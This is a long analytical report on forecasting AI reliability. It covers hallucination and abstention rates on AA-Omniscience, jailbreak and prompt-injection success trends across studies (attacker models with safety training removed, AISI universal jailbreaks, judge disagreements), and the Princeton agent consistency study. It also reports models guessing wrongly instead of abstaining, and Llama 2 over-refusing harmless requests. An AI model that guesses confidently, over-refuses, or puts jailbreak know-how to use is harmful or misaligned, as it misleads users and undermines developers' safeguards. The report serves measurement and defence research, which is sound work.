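No single formula can convert error rates on Vectara's old articles into rates on its new ones. On the old articles, gpt-oss-120b had a slightly lower rate than Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, but on the new ones its rate was at least three times Gemini's. A formula that turns higher old rates into higher new rates would keep the two models in their original order. The small difference on the old articles could have been chance, but the difference on the new ones is too large for that, so a formula that gave both models similar new rates would be badly wrong for at least one of them. Faithfulness to a short news story is apparently a poor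 guide to faithfulness to a long technical manual, so forecasts for the new test need a new series of scores on the new articles.

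## Guessing and abstaining on AA-Omniscience

AA-Omniscience, which Artificial Analysis launched in November 2025, tests a model's recall of facts without giving it a source text. Vectara's test instead checks whether a model's summary is faithful to a text it is given. Because AA-Omniscience reports both accuracy and the hallucination rate, a forecaster can extrapolate models' knowledge and their tendency to guess separately.

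### How the test works

The first version has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software, science and the humanities. Models answer without web search or other tools. They are told to give only the answer, and that admitting ignorance is better than getting the answer wrong. An AI grader marks each answer as correct, partially correct, wrong or not attempted. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a question about the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, for which "24.8" is correct, "25" is partially correct and "28.0" is wrong.

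The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all questions not answered correctly, including those with partially correct answers. The headline score is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, and is now called the net score (originally the Omniscience Index). Guessing therefore raises a model's expected score only when the guess is more than 50% likely to be correct. A model that abstained on every question would score zero, which would have put it fourth among the 36 models tested at launch.

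Readers can also use the net score to calculate missing figures. Accuracy minus the net score gives the wrong-answer rate, and dividing that rate by the share of questions not answered correctly gives the hallucination rate.

OpenAI's GPT-5 wrote, filtered and revised the questions. Jackson and colleagues also tested them on models from many developers to check that they were hard enough. Because the questions were chosen to be hard for the models of 2025, later models may look better by comparison than they should, as may have happened on TruthfulQA. Newer training data should help later models only a little, since fewer than 2% of the questions depend on facts first published in 2025.

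With 6,000 questions, the standard error of an accuracy score is about 0.6 points, but the same model's score has sometimes changed by more than that. Gemini 3 Pro had 53% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate at its release in November 2025, and 56% and 91% in a March 2026 edition of the results. GPT-5 and Grok 4 also gained about two points of accuracy, so the most likely cause is a change in the grading or the questions. After GPT-5.6 Luna became the grader in August 2026, most models' scores on the overall Intelligence Index changed by less than a point, according to Artificial Analysis (2026), but AA-Omniscience is only part of that index.

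### Three developers on the first version

The table lists each developer's main models at the highest reasoning setting with a published score. Most figures come from the March 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*. The Claude Opus 4.1 figures come from the launch announcement, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience* (2025), and the paper. The hallucination rates for GPT-5.5, Opus 5 and the Fable models are calculated from rounded scores, so they could be off by about 4 points.

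| Model (setting) | Released | Accuracy | Hallucination rate | Wrong-answer rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | June 2025 | 39% | 87% | 53% |
| Gemini 3 Pro (high) | November 2025 | 56% | 91% | 40% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | February 2026 | 55% | 50% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 (reasoning) | August 2025 | 36% | 48% | 31% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 (reasoning) | November 2025 | 46% | 60% | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (max) | February 2026 | 46% | 61% | 33% |
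| Claude Opus 5 (max) | by August 2026 | 61% | 62% | 24% |
| Claude Fable 5 (max) | June 2026 | 65% | 63% | 22% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | by September 2026 | 67% | 73% | 24% |
| GPT-5 (high) | August 2025 | 41% | 82% | 49% |
| GPT-5.1 (high) | November 2025 | 38% | 51% | 32% |
| GPT-5.2 (xhigh) | December 2025 | 44% | 80% | 45% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex (xhigh) | February 2026 | 52% | 87% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 (xhigh) | April 2026 | 57% | 86% | 37% |

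Accuracy mostly rises across generations, but the hallucination rate changes differently for each developer. Google's was close to 90% for two generations and then dropped by 41 points. Anthropic's started much lower and rose gradually. OpenAI's fell by 31 points with GPT-5.1, then rose by more than that over the next two models.

Part of OpenAI's reversal comes from the reasoning setting. At medium effort, GPT-5.2 had 38% accuracy and a 61% hallucination rate, compared with 44% and 80% at xhigh. The higher setting raised the share of right answers by 6 points and the share of wrong answers by 7. Reasoning makes Anthropic's models guess less. Opus 4.6's hallucination rate fell from 76% without reasoning to 61% at its maximum setting. A forecaster therefore can't apply the same correction for reasoning effort to every developer.

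The scores for GPT-5.5 come from the April 2026 edition of Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience*, and those for Opus 5 and Fable 5 come from the August edition. In the September edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a net score of 43 at xhigh. That edition lists only the three highest accuracy scores, and Astra's isn't among them, so its accuracy was at most about 65%. Combined with the net score, this means its hallucination rate was at most about two thirds, well below GPT-5.5's 86%.

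Missing data can also look like a trend break. The March edition lists Opus 4.1's hallucination rate as 0%. That is almost certainly a blank entry, because the launch figure was 48%.

### Ignorance and guessing

The split used for o1 and o3 on PersonQA, $w = (1-r)\,h$, works here too, with $r$ as accuracy and $h$ as the hallucination rate. From one generation to the next, the change in wrong answers is the product of two factors:

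$$\frac{w_2}{w_1} = \frac{1-r_2}{1-r_1}\times\frac{h_2}{h_1}.$$

The first factor mostly reflects knowledge and the second reflects willingness to guess.

| Step | Not answered correctly | Hallucination rate | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro to 3 Pro | × 0.72 | × 1.04 | × 0.75 |
| Gemini 3 Pro to 3.1 Pro | × 1.01 | × 0.55 | × 0.56 |
| GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 | × 1.05 | × 0.63 | × 0.66 |
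| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.2 | × 0.90 | × 1.55 | × 1.40 |
| Opus 4.1 to Opus 4.5 | × 0.85 | × 1.25 | × 1.06 |
| Opus 4.6 to Opus 5 | × 0.73 | × 1.00 | × 0.73 |

Google reduced wrong answers twice, first by raising accuracy and then by getting the model to abstain more often. Gemini 3 Pro answered many more questions correctly than 2.5 Pro but was about as likely to guess rather than abstain on the rest. At its release, it had 53% accuracy and an 88% hallucination rate, so it answered about 41% of the questions incorrectly. Gemini 3.1 Pro had similar accuracy but answered only 22% incorrectly because it abstained far more often.

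A model can gain knowledge without lowering its wrong-answer rate. Opus 4.5 answered 10 percentage points more of the questions correctly than Opus 4.1, but it guessed more often on the rest, so its share of wrong answers hardly changed.

The two factors are partly dependent, because some guesses turn out to be right and a model that abstains more should therefore lose some accuracy. Gemini 3.1 Pro lost very little compared with 3 Pro, giving about 27 fewer wrong answers for every right answer it lost. GPT-5.1, which abstained more than GPT-5, gave only about 5 fewer wrong answers for every right answer it lost. The scores don't show whether Gemini 3.1 Pro did better because it was much better at recognising which of its guesses were bad, or because it had also learned new facts that made up for the right guesses it no longer made.

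The hallucination rate also becomes harder to interpret as accuracy rises, because it covers fewer and probably harder questions. It rose by about 10 points between Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, while the wrong-answer rate and accuracy each rose by only 2 points and the net score stayed at 43. Someone who mainly cares how many wrong answers reach users would see little difference between the two models.

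### New questions in October 2026

In October 2026 Artificial Analysis replaced the test with version 1.1, which has 3,000 questions. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the firm removed saturated questions and the 600 it had published, added new ones, and corrected those that were ambiguous or had errors. The firm warns that scores on the two versions are not directly comparable.

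Removing questions that a model answers correctly changes its accuracy and wrong-answer rate but not its hallucination rate. Suppose a model answers 3,600 of 6,000 questions correctly, gets 1,200 wrong and abstains on 1,200. If the tester removes 3,000 easy questions that the model got right, its accuracy falls from 60% to 20% and its wrong-answer rate doubles from 20% to 40%. The hallucination rate stays at 50% because it excludes correct answers. The real revision also added and corrected questions, so the hallucination rate could have shifted too, but it should still be more comparable across versions than accuracy.

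These are the version 1.1 results for the latest models:

| Model (setting) | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (medium) | 4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 50% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (max) | 57% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (max) | 59% |

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* gives the figures for Argon and for Carbon at medium effort, and the scores behind Fable 5.2's rate. The firm's *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) gives the figures for Opus 5.5 and for Carbon at high effort, and its *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) gives the figure for GPT-6.2 Astra.

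Google's fall from 50% to 4% is much too large to blame on the new questions, since the other developers' latest models still guess on at least half of the questions they can't answer. The increase from 4% for Argon to 11% for Carbon at the same setting is less alarming than it looks as a ratio, because even if Carbon had answered only half the questions correctly, it would have given wrong answers to less than 6% of all questions.

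Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67, so it gets 12% of the questions wrong. Its improvement over Fable 5.1's 67% accuracy is probably larger than 12 points, because most models score lower on version 1.1. Its hallucination rate is less certain. The rate is based only on the roughly 630 questions it didn't answer correctly, which gives a standard error of 2 points, and rounding in the published scores means the rate could be anywhere from 51% to 63%.

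Argon almost never guesses, but it also answers fewer questions correctly than Fable 5.2. The three best net scores on version 1.1 all belong to Fable 5.2 at different settings, and the lowest of them is 64. Argon's accuracy was no higher than about 66%, because with its hallucination rate of 4%, a higher accuracy would have beaten that score. Which model is more reliable depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. If a wrong answer does twice as much harm as a right one does good, Argon would be more reliable than Fable 5.2 as long as it answers at least 58% of the questions correctly.

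The current Intelligence Index gives developers a direct reason to train models to abstain, although most other tests still reward guessing. Accuracy on AA-Omniscience counts for 10% of the index, and one minus the hallucination rate counts for 5%. Cutting the hallucination rate from 50% to 4% therefore adds 2.3 points to a model's overall score, as much as a 23-point gain in accuracy. Nothing published shows that the index caused Google's change. But when a widely watched ranking starts to reward a behaviour, it could plausibly break a trend, and forecasters could not predict that break from earlier scores.

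### A small hindcast

The first version has enough scores for a rough test of extrapolation. The test uses models in the main Gemini, Opus and GPT lines that were out by the end of 2025. It fits a straight line to the log-odds of each measure against the generation number, then extends the line to forecast the next model. A second forecast does the same with the models out by March 1, 2026. It counts GPT-5.4, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 as generations but doesn't use their scores. For comparison, a simpler forecast assumes that the next model repeats the last score.

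| Model forecast | Accuracy: line | Last score | Result | Hallucination rate: line | Last score | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72% | 56% | 55% | 94% | 91% | 50% |
| Opus 4.6 | 56% | 46% | 46% | 71% | 60% | 61% |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | 44% | 44% | 52% | 70% | 80% | 87% |
| Opus 5 | 64% | 46% | 61% | 79% | 61% | 62% |
| GPT-5.5 | 57% | 52% | 57% | 89% | 87% | 86% |

Extrapolating the line missed accuracy by 7 points on average and the hallucination rate by 18. Repeating the last score did better, missing accuracy by 6 points and the hallucination rate by 10. Accuracy was easier to forecast with either method.

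The line predicted accuracy better than assuming no change in the last two cases, where the forecast had to skip unscored models. For Opus 5, which came three releases after Opus 4.6, the line missed by 3 points, while assuming no change missed by 15. A trend may be worth using when progress can add up over several generations, even if it is too noisy to predict the next release, but two cases are very thin evidence for that.

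Gemini 3.1 Pro accounts for most of the average miss on the hallucination rate. Without it, repeating the last hallucination rate misses by 2 points on average, compared with 7 for accuracy. But the two cutoff dates happen to skip OpenAI's largest swings. The first table contains ten steps from one model to the next listed in its line, counting Fable separately from Opus. Across all ten, accuracy changed by 7 points on average and the hallucination rate by 14.

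Accuracy fell in only two of the ten steps, by at most 3 points. The hallucination rate rose by more than a point in six steps, barely moved in two, and fell by 31 and 41 points in the other two. A forecast of steady improvement would usually have been wrong about the direction, and a forecast of gradual increases would have missed both large falls. Other developers' rates have also fallen suddenly. xAI's Grok 4 had a rate of 64%, compared with 17% for a Grok 4.20 model in the April edition.

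These results depend on the settings chosen. With GPT-5.2 at medium effort instead of xhigh, the rise from GPT-5.1 would be 9 points instead of 28. In addition, GPT-5.3 Codex is a coding model, and the scores of OpenAI's earlier Codex models don't exactly match those of its general models.

Two bad forecasts can also combine into one that looks good. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the line predicted 72% accuracy and a 94% hallucination rate, both far too high. Together they imply a wrong-answer rate of 27%, fairly close to the actual 22%. A forecaster who checked only that number would have thought the method worked and kept expecting Google's models to guess on nearly everything they didn't know. Even with Gemini 3.1 Pro's score added, the line gives 37% for Google's next model, nine times the rate Gemini 4 Argon recorded.

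### Model size

The number of parameters is a possible alternative to the generation number for predicting reliability. Developers usually publish it for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Jackson and colleagues found that larger open-weight models were clearly more accurate but did not consistently have lower hallucination rates.

Alibaba's Qwen3.5 models allow a cleaner comparison because they come from one developer and one generation. The scores below are from the March edition. Where it lists a model with reasoning both on and off, the score is for reasoning on.

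| Total parameters | Accuracy | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 1% | 37% |
| 4 billion | 13% | 80% |
| 9 billion | 15% | 82% |
| 27 billion | 21% | 80% |
| 35 billion | 20% | 84% |
| 122 billion | 25% | 85% |
| 397 billion | 31% | 89% |

Accuracy rises almost linearly with the logarithm of model size, by about 10.5 points per tenfold increase. The hallucination rate also rises, by about 4 points per tenfold increase from the 4-billion-parameter model upwards. The overall wrong-answer rate still falls, but only from 70% to 61% as size grows a hundredfold.

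The Qwen3.5 accuracy line also fits some other developers' models. Elon Musk has said that Grok 4 has 3 trillion parameters. At that size the line predicts 41% accuracy, which is what Grok 4 scored. The exact match is partly luck, since the line overestimates the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B by 5 points. But extending the trend in hallucination rates to 3 trillion parameters gives about 92%, far above Grok 4's 64%.

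Models of the same size can differ widely in how often they guess. Llama 3.1 8B and Granite 3.3 8B both have about 8 billion parameters and answer 8% to 9% of the questions correctly, but their hallucination rates are 42% and 93%. MiniCPM5-1B, one of the smallest models on the list, has the lowest rate in the August edition, at 1%. A very small model can rank first on this measure by declining nearly every question, even if it isn't very useful.

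A developer can also change the hallucination rate sharply from one release to the next. Z.ai more than doubled the size of its main model with GLM-5, according to *GLM-5 Scales Up*. On AA-Omniscience, the hallucination rate fell from 90% for GLM-4.7 to 34% for GLM-5, while accuracy slipped from 29% to 27%. The extra parameters probably don't explain the drop, because larger models are normally more accurate and GLM-5 was not. Xiaomi's MiMo-V2-Flash had a similar drop within a single generation, from 91% for the original model to 48% for the February 2026 update, while accuracy fell by 5 points.

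## Jailbreak success rates from model to model

Whether a model guesses on AA-Omniscience depends largely on how its developer trained it, but a jailbreak's success also depends on the attacker, who can look for a new method when an old one stops working. Published attacks usually succeed less often on newer models, but specialists given a few hours have found attacks that work even on models released in 2026.

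### Old attacks on newer models

*JailMeter* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applied 11 published jailbreak methods to 60 harmful questions and tried the resulting 660 attacks on four of Meta's Llama models and eight of OpenAI's GPT models. Attack success rates were generally lower for newer models, most clearly within a family. Each method's success rate on a given model comes from only 60 questions, so a rate near 50% has a standard error of about 6.5 percentage points, and small differences between successive models are weak evidence of a real change.

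Small models often failed to follow a jailbreak's complicated instructions and produced incoherent or off-topic text, which Huang and colleagues counted as a failed attack. A small model's successor could therefore be easier to jailbreak simply because it is more competent.

Retesting old attacks also makes progress look faster than it is. Researchers publish an attack because it works on current models, and developers can then train the next model to resist it. Suppose the best attack on one model works on 80% of requests, and the developer reduces that to 10% in the successor, but a new attack works on 60% of requests to the successor. Retesting the old attack would show a fall from 80% to 10%, while the success rate of the best available attack has fallen only from 80% to 60%.

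OpenAI says it expected GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol to do worse than GPT-6 Astra on its fixed set of jailbreak prompts, because attacker models wrote those prompts to break earlier GPT models. Half the prompts came from an attacker model that OpenAI had not used to produce training data, which makes the test somewhat fairer. Astra also did better than earlier models against attackers that changed their approach during a conversation. This is stronger evidence of progress, although those attackers also came from OpenAI's internal testing.

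Prompt injection attacks try to hijack an agent by placing instructions in text it reads, and their measured success rate can depend heavily on which attacks are tested. Between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra, the rate fell from 3.77% to 0.21% on OpenAI's internal test and from 27.0% to 8.5% on a set of 1,810 attacks from competitions run by Gray Swan, a company that tests AI security. If each rate fell by the same proportion again, the next model's rates would be about 0.01% on the first test and 2.7% on the second.

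The success rate fell by 94% on OpenAI's internal test but by 69% on Gray Swan's. The likelier explanation is that OpenAI trained Astra against an automated attacker called GPT-Red and also used GPT-Red for the test. The counting rules differ too, since Gray Swan allowed 15 attempts per scenario and OpenAI averaged over single queries. But if attempts are independent, converting Gray Swan's figures to single attempts only changes the fall from 69% to 72%. Even Gray Swan's attacks date from April 2026 or earlier, months before Astra came out.

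### What counts as a success

The same attack can appear to work nearly always or almost never, depending on the judge. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of judging responses to eight types of attack, tested on three small open-weight models with 50 harmful requests. The first, keyword matching, counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on people's preferences between answers. The third is a language model, Qwen3-30B, which follows the scoring instructions of StrongREJECT, an earlier test, and checks whether the answer is specific and convincing.

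| Judge | One type of attack | Average of all eight |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword matching | 96.0% | 68.3% |
| Trained classifier | 62.7% | 20.0% |
| Qwen3-30B | 2.7% | 26.8% |

The first two judges ranked the attack in the middle column first, and the third ranked it last. Nguyen and colleagues read the final responses from one of the three models and found that 31 of 50 just repeated the request in English. These responses contained no refusal phrase but were useless to an attacker.

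Qwen3-30B wasn't always the strictest judge. It labeled 37.3% of another attack's attempts as successes, while the classifier labeled none. Its 2.7% figure for the first attack may be wrong, because nobody has checked this judge against human labels.

Huang and colleagues checked several other judges against human labels for 330 GPT-4o mini responses that contained no obvious refusal. The published precision and recall imply that people counted 73 of the 330 as real successes, or 22%. One existing judge would have reported 92% and another, a version of StrongREJECT, about 8%. Huang and colleagues' new judge agreed with the human labels 97% of the time, and the smaller version they used to compare the 12 models agreed 95% of the time. The labels cover only GPT-4o mini's responses, so the judge could be less accurate on other models.

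The version of StrongREJECT in that comparison missed about three quarters of the real successes. If Qwen3-30B made errors at the same rate, the true figure would be about 7% rather than 2.7%. This correction is rough because the responses and the judging model were different, but the corrected rate is still far below 96%.

Keyword matching could reverse a trend. OpenAI now scores models mainly on whether a response is safe, whether or not it is a refusal. Keyword matching would count a newer model as jailbroken if it answered a dangerous question with harmless general advice and no apology, but would pass an older model that said "I'm sorry".

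The attack success rate also depends on the number of attempts. Llama 2 refused all 50 requests when each was asked once without a jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues then repeated each request 100 times in the same words and counted it as a success if any attempt succeeded. The attack success rate was 100% when judged by keyword matching and 50% when judged by Qwen3-30B. Some responses were incoherent or unrelated to the request, so part of that 50% may come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flags just 0.7% of harmless responses will, on average, flag at least one of 100 harmless responses for half the requests.

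Changing the number of attempts allowed can also change which attack looks best. On one model, one attack's success rate was 32 points higher than another's under the original settings, but 50 points lower after Nguyen and colleagues gave both the same maximum number of responses. They had also simplified the first attack's search for a successful prompt, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

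### Attackers that are also models

A forecaster could try to include the attacker's ability in the trend. Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) did this in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming* by having language models attack one another. They removed the safety training from 22 open-weight models so that they would agree to act as attackers, and ran four automated attack methods against 29 target models. Each method had up to 25 attempts at each of 50 harmful requests. For each of the more than 600 pairs of attacker and target, they kept the success rate of the best method.

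The measure of ability was MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to the MMLU exam. An attacker's average success rate rose almost in a straight line with its score. Targets became harder to jailbreak as their own scores rose, gradually at first and then quickly once they overtook the best attacker, which scored about 62%. Excluding four early Llama models that didn't fit, a curve based on the target's score accounted for 83% of the variation in the highest success rate against each target ($R^2 = 0.83$).

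Panfilov and colleagues then fitted a line for each target in log-odds. If $a$ is the attacker's exam score, $t$ the target's and $s$ the attack success rate, the capability gap is

$$\delta = \ln\frac{a}{1-a} - \ln\frac{t}{1-t},$$

and the fitted line is

$$\ln\frac{s}{1-s} = k\delta + b.$$

The typical line had $k = 1.73$ and $b = -0.79$, so an attacker exactly as capable as its target succeeds 31% of the time. When the target scores near the top of the exam, halving its error rate roughly doubles its odds of a right answer, which cuts the odds of a successful jailbreak by a factor of about 3.3.

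To forecast how often human attackers will succeed, Panfilov and colleagues treated a person as an attacker with a score of 89.8%. The formula gives these rates.

| Target's exam score | Forecast success rate for a human attacker |
|---|---|
| 80% | 64% |
| 89.8% | 31% |
| 95% | 11% |
| 99% | 0.7% |

The forecast depends heavily on small differences between high exam scores, and faulty questions could stop those scores from rising. If errors in the answer key capped scores at 95%, the formula would never forecast less than 11%, however much the models improved.

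It also assumes that someone's skill at jailbreaking matches their exam score, and that today's automated attacks will remain representative of human ones. Panfilov and colleagues point out that people keep learning and can apply a trick from one harmful request to another. Among the automated attackers, success correlated more closely with scores in the social sciences than with scores in science and mathematics, so a general exam score may not measure some of the skills that make a good attacker. Better attack methods also shifted the curve, so that jailbreaks remained feasible across a larger capability gap between target and attacker.

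In one test of the method, a curve fitted only to Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models closely matched the results for leading closed models from Google and OpenAI. The closed models were all more capable than any attacker in the study, so the test covers only the part of the curve where attacks mostly fail.

The four exceptions, the three sizes of Llama 2 and the smallest early Llama 3 model (8 billion parameters), resisted attackers far more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues suspect that Llama 2's training made it refuse too many requests, including some harmless ones, and that the Llama 3 model had adversarial training. Later Llama models returned to the general trend, so a forecaster who expected them to keep Llama 2's unusual resistance would have been too optimistic.

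This is hard to reconcile with the falling rates that Huang and colleagues report for Llama models by release date. The two studies used different attacks and judges, and perhaps different Llama models. At the least, the direction of the trend within one model family is less settled than either study alone suggests.

### Large gaps between developers

Giskard's *In-depth Analysis* plots safety scores for more than 50 models by release date. The scores come from Phare, a test with separate modules for hallucination, bias, harmful content and jailbreaks. Newer models are generally safer, but there has been little progress on factuality, misinformation or the jailbreaks known as encoding attacks. Giskard gives an $R^2$ of 0.00 for a trend line of safety scores against release date, so release date accounts for essentially none of the variation.

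The differences between developers are much larger. *Phare LLM benchmark V2* (Berenstein, 2025) reports that every Anthropic model resisted more than 75% of jailbreaks, while every Google model except Gemini 3 Pro resisted less than half, and the lowest resisted only 27%. According to Giskard's *Methodology*, the jailbreak module has about 4,600 samples, all using known types of attack, so developers could have read about the methods that worked on their models.

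Giskard sells security testing, so a finding that safety has stalled is good for its business. But Google DeepMind helps fund Phare, and Google's models still got poor results. Giskard keeps most of the jailbreak samples private, which makes it harder for developers to train on them but also harder for outsiders to check the results.

Jailbreak success rates pooled across developers can show almost no trend even when each developer is making steady progress. Suppose attacks on one developer's three successive models succeed 20%, 15% and 10% of the time, and attacks on a rival's succeed 60%, 55% and 50% of the time. A single line fitted to all six rates has an $R^2$ of only 0.04, because the gap between the developers is much larger than the change over time. Someone planning to use a particular developer's next model would do better to extrapolate from that developer's own results.

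The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found a similarly weak relationship between safety and capability. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares models' scores on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, with how well they resisted attacks from a public competition. The $R^2$ was 0.097. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk from the same month, AISI's Xander Davies said that more capable models tended to be slightly more robust, but he attributed the main improvements to developers' effort and investment rather than to smarter models.

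Several differences between the studies could explain why Panfilov and colleagues found such a strong relationship with ability when AISI found almost none. Panfilov and colleagues' targets ranged from a Llama model with a billion parameters to OpenAI's o3, and a wide range of ability makes any relationship with ability easier to see. They also gave every target the same safety instructions. AISI's attacks came from people. If those people were far better at jailbreaking than any of the models were at resisting, the fitted curve would predict high success rates against every model and little difference between them.

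### Hours of expert work

Success rates are much less informative when a skilled attacker can eventually break every model. AISI has found a universal jailbreak, one that works across a range of harmful requests, in every system it has tested, so it also measures how long its experts take to find one.

The time needed to jailbreak a leading system into answering requests about biological weapons and similar dangers rose roughly fortyfold, from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours, between two systems released six months apart. A publicly known weakness was enough to jailbreak the first, but the second required a new attack. If the time rose fortyfold again, a system released six months later would take about 300 hours to jailbreak.

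The figures from 2026 are much lower, though they concern cyberattacks instead of biology. AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but AISI could not verify the final version. AISI also found universal cyber jailbreaks for the next main model, GPT-5.6, in every round of testing before launch, some within hours, according to the security vendor Penligent, which cites OpenAI's system card. OpenAI's own automated search for universal jailbreaks had used more than 700,000 GPU hours, or about 80 years on a single chip, according to its *GPT-5.6* system card.

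These results don't show that defences against biological misuse have stopped improving. AISI found that jailbreaks for other subjects were often much easier to find, even on the same model, because developers put their strongest safeguards on biology. AISI's red-team posts up to November 2026 don't update the comparison, so the fortyfold increase still comes from a single pair of systems.

The fortyfold increase may not be between two models from the same developer, because AISI didn't name the systems. Davies said in *State of Jailbreaks* that experts needed about 30 minutes to jailbreak some developers' models and about five hours for others'. That is a tenfold difference between developers at around the same time, so part of the fortyfold increase could come from comparing one developer's weakly defended models with another's strongly defended ones.

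Davies also called expert time a rough measure. An expert may get lucky or already know of a similar weakness, and better tools can shorten the search even if the model hasn't changed. In February 2026, AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems, which could replace hours of expert work with computing time.

Measuring the cost of a jailbreak in money would cover both labour and computing. FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation, began doing this in July 2026 with *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, which estimates how much an attacker would have to spend to jailbreak each of four leading models reliably under the same conditions. If FAR.AI repeats the test on later models, the results could form a better series than success rates or expert hours. Estimates based on a fixed method would still need updating whenever someone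 found a cheaper method.

### Forecasting both sides

Developers can point to improvement. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* describes stronger safeguards against cyber abuse with every launch since February 2026, and the drop on Gray Swan's attacks supports the claim that Astra is harder to hijack than its predecessor. The rise from minutes to hours in AISI's biology tests also matters in practice, because an amateur would probably need far longer than an expert. It is reasonable to forecast that today's attacks will succeed less often against the next release from a developer that keeps investing in safeguards.

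A forecast of jailbreak success rates based on known attacks may not hold for new ones. Tests of image classifiers can set a limit on how much an attacker may alter a picture, but real attackers don't have to keep to a list of known methods. AISI's experts didn't have to either, and they broke every system they tested.

The formula from Panfilov and colleagues can express both views. Suppose each new generation doubles the target's odds of a right answer on the exam, and the attacker starts with the same odds as the target. If the attacker never improves, the success rate falls from 31% to 12% in the next generation and 4% in the one after. If attackers use AI tools that improve as fast as the targets, the gap stays at zero and the success rate at 31%. A forecaster can't tell which case to expect from the targets' record alone, because the targets are the same in both. The second case seems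 closer to what AISI has found, although its tests measure effort rather than a success rate.

The problem is worse for a model already in use, because it stays the same while attackers improve. By the same formula, an attacker with an exam score of 62% succeeds about 20% of the time against a target that scores 70%. Once attackers can download a model that scores 85%, the success rate against the same target rises to 68%. If a company tests its system at launch and never updates it, the success rate of attacks on that system could therefore more than triple.

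## Consistency and calibration of AI agents: the Princeton study

Jailbreak tests measure failures that an attacker provokes, but AI agents also fail on ordinary requests, and may get a repeated request wrong after getting it right the first time. In February 2026, Rabanser and colleagues at Princeton University published a preprint measuring this kind of unreliability in 14 models released over 18 months. Agents had become much more accurate in that time but only slightly more reliable. The final version reached the same conclusion for 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

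The team used two tests. GAIA has 165 tasks that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and the agent's short response has to match the answer key. In τ-bench, the agent handles airline customer service by talking to a simulated customer and changing bookings in a database. It succeeds if the database ends up in the right state. The team used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks, because Cuadron and colleagues (2025) had found errors in the other 24.

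Each agent attempted every task five times. The team turned off deliberate randomness in a model's output where the model allowed it, but results still varied because of factors such as rounding and server load. The agents then repeated the tasks under three kinds of disturbance: reworded instructions, changed data formats, and a 20% chance of a simulated fault, such as a timeout, whenever the agent used a tool. GPT-4o wrote the rewordings, which imitate real users' typos and abbreviations. After each task, the team asked the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100.

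### What the scores measure

Overall reliability is the average of three scores between 0 and 1, for consistency, robustness and predictability. The main part of consistency is outcome consistency. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its attempts at a task, its score for that task is

$$(2\hat p - 1)^2.$$

The score is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, and 0 if it succeeds exactly half the time. Suppose three agents each attempt five tasks five times.

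| Agent | Successes on each task | Accuracy | Outcome consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5, 5, 5, 0, 0 | 60% | 1.00 |
| B | 5, 5, 4, 1, 0 | 60% | 0.74 |
| C | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 60% | 0.04 |

Someone using agent A can learn which tasks to give it. Agent C might fail at any of them, and if its attempts are independent, it has an 8% chance of doing the same task correctly five times in a row. The consistency score also covers whether the agent takes similar actions in a similar order and uses similar amounts of time and money.

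Prompt robustness is accuracy on the reworded instructions divided by accuracy on the originals, capped at 1. An agent that drops from 80% to 72% scores 0.9. The team calculated robustness to tool faults and to changed data formats the same way, then averaged the three scores.

Calibration measures whether an agent's confidence matches its success rate. If an agent reports 90% confidence on a group of tasks and gets 70% of them right, the gap is 20 points. The calibration score is 1 minus the average gap. Discrimination measures whether the agent is more confident when it succeeds than when it fails. The score is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the agent was more confident about the success, so random confidence gives 0.5. An agent that is 70% sure of everything and right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help users decide which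 answers to check.

For the predictability score, the team combined both properties in a version of the Brier score:

$$1 - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{i=1}^{T}(c_i - y_i)^2.$$

Here $T$ is the number of tasks, $c_i$ is the agent's confidence on task $i$, from 0 to 1, and $y_i$ is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.

### Trends by dimension

Overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and barely on GAIA. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's fixed set of tools makes it easier for agents to behave consistently, while the open web gives them more ways to go wrong.

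Consistency improved little. Agents tended to take the same kinds of action on each attempt, but in a different order. Smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones, or more so, perhaps because larger models have more ways to solve a task. Most agents handled tool faults and changed data formats well, but surprisingly, rewording the instructions still made many of them less accurate.

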